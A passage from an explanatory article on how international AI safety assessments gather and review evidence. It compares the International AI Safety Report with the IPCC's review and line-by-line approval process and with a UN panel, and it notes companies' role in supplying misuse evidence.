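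A government can avoid part of this problem by publishing an assessment, as the NCSC does. An international panel can then cite it like any other public document, as one government's opinion. This works best when the government names the organisation responsible, which the UK government did not do for Annex B.

Companies now supply some of the evidence that came from intelligence in 2023. They can see how criminals and hostile states misuse their products, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report relied on their security analyses to show that attackers were using AI. As with the 2023 intelligence, outsiders cannot inspect the records behind these analyses, and the report warned that companies keep much important information private. But companies usually put their names on their analyses and describe particular cases, so readers learn more about the basis for the claims than they did from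 Annex B.

### The climate panel as a model

In his speech, Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired his proposal. The IPCC also relies on published research and avoids telling governments which policies to choose, but its procedures are much stricter. Authors must respond to every reviewer comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the responses. It has official scales for probability and confidence. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

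When governments must approve a report line by line, they can't easily dismiss its findings later, but each gets a chance to weaken sentences it dislikes. An AI report approved this way would need the United States and China to agree on each line about the risks of their own companies' products. No government has to approve the International AI Safety Report, so it can be more direct, but no government has committed itself to its findings.

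Speed is an even bigger difficulty. A full IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years. At that pace, an AI assessment begun at Bletchley would appear around the end of the decade. The climate changes slowly enough for such a report to remain useful, but AI changes so quickly that even the yearly reports needed two updates in autumn 2025.

The UN panel looks more like the IPCC because it is a UN body with a broad subject. Its preliminary report covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the environment, according to Xinhua. Covering more subjects does not improve the evidence, and the panel will face the same choice between speed and thorough review.

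Bengio and colleagues could publish review comments, as the IPCC does, without adopting its slow process of government approval. Readers could then see, for example, whether Anthropic had asked for changes to the passage on biological weapons that relies on Anthropic's own study.
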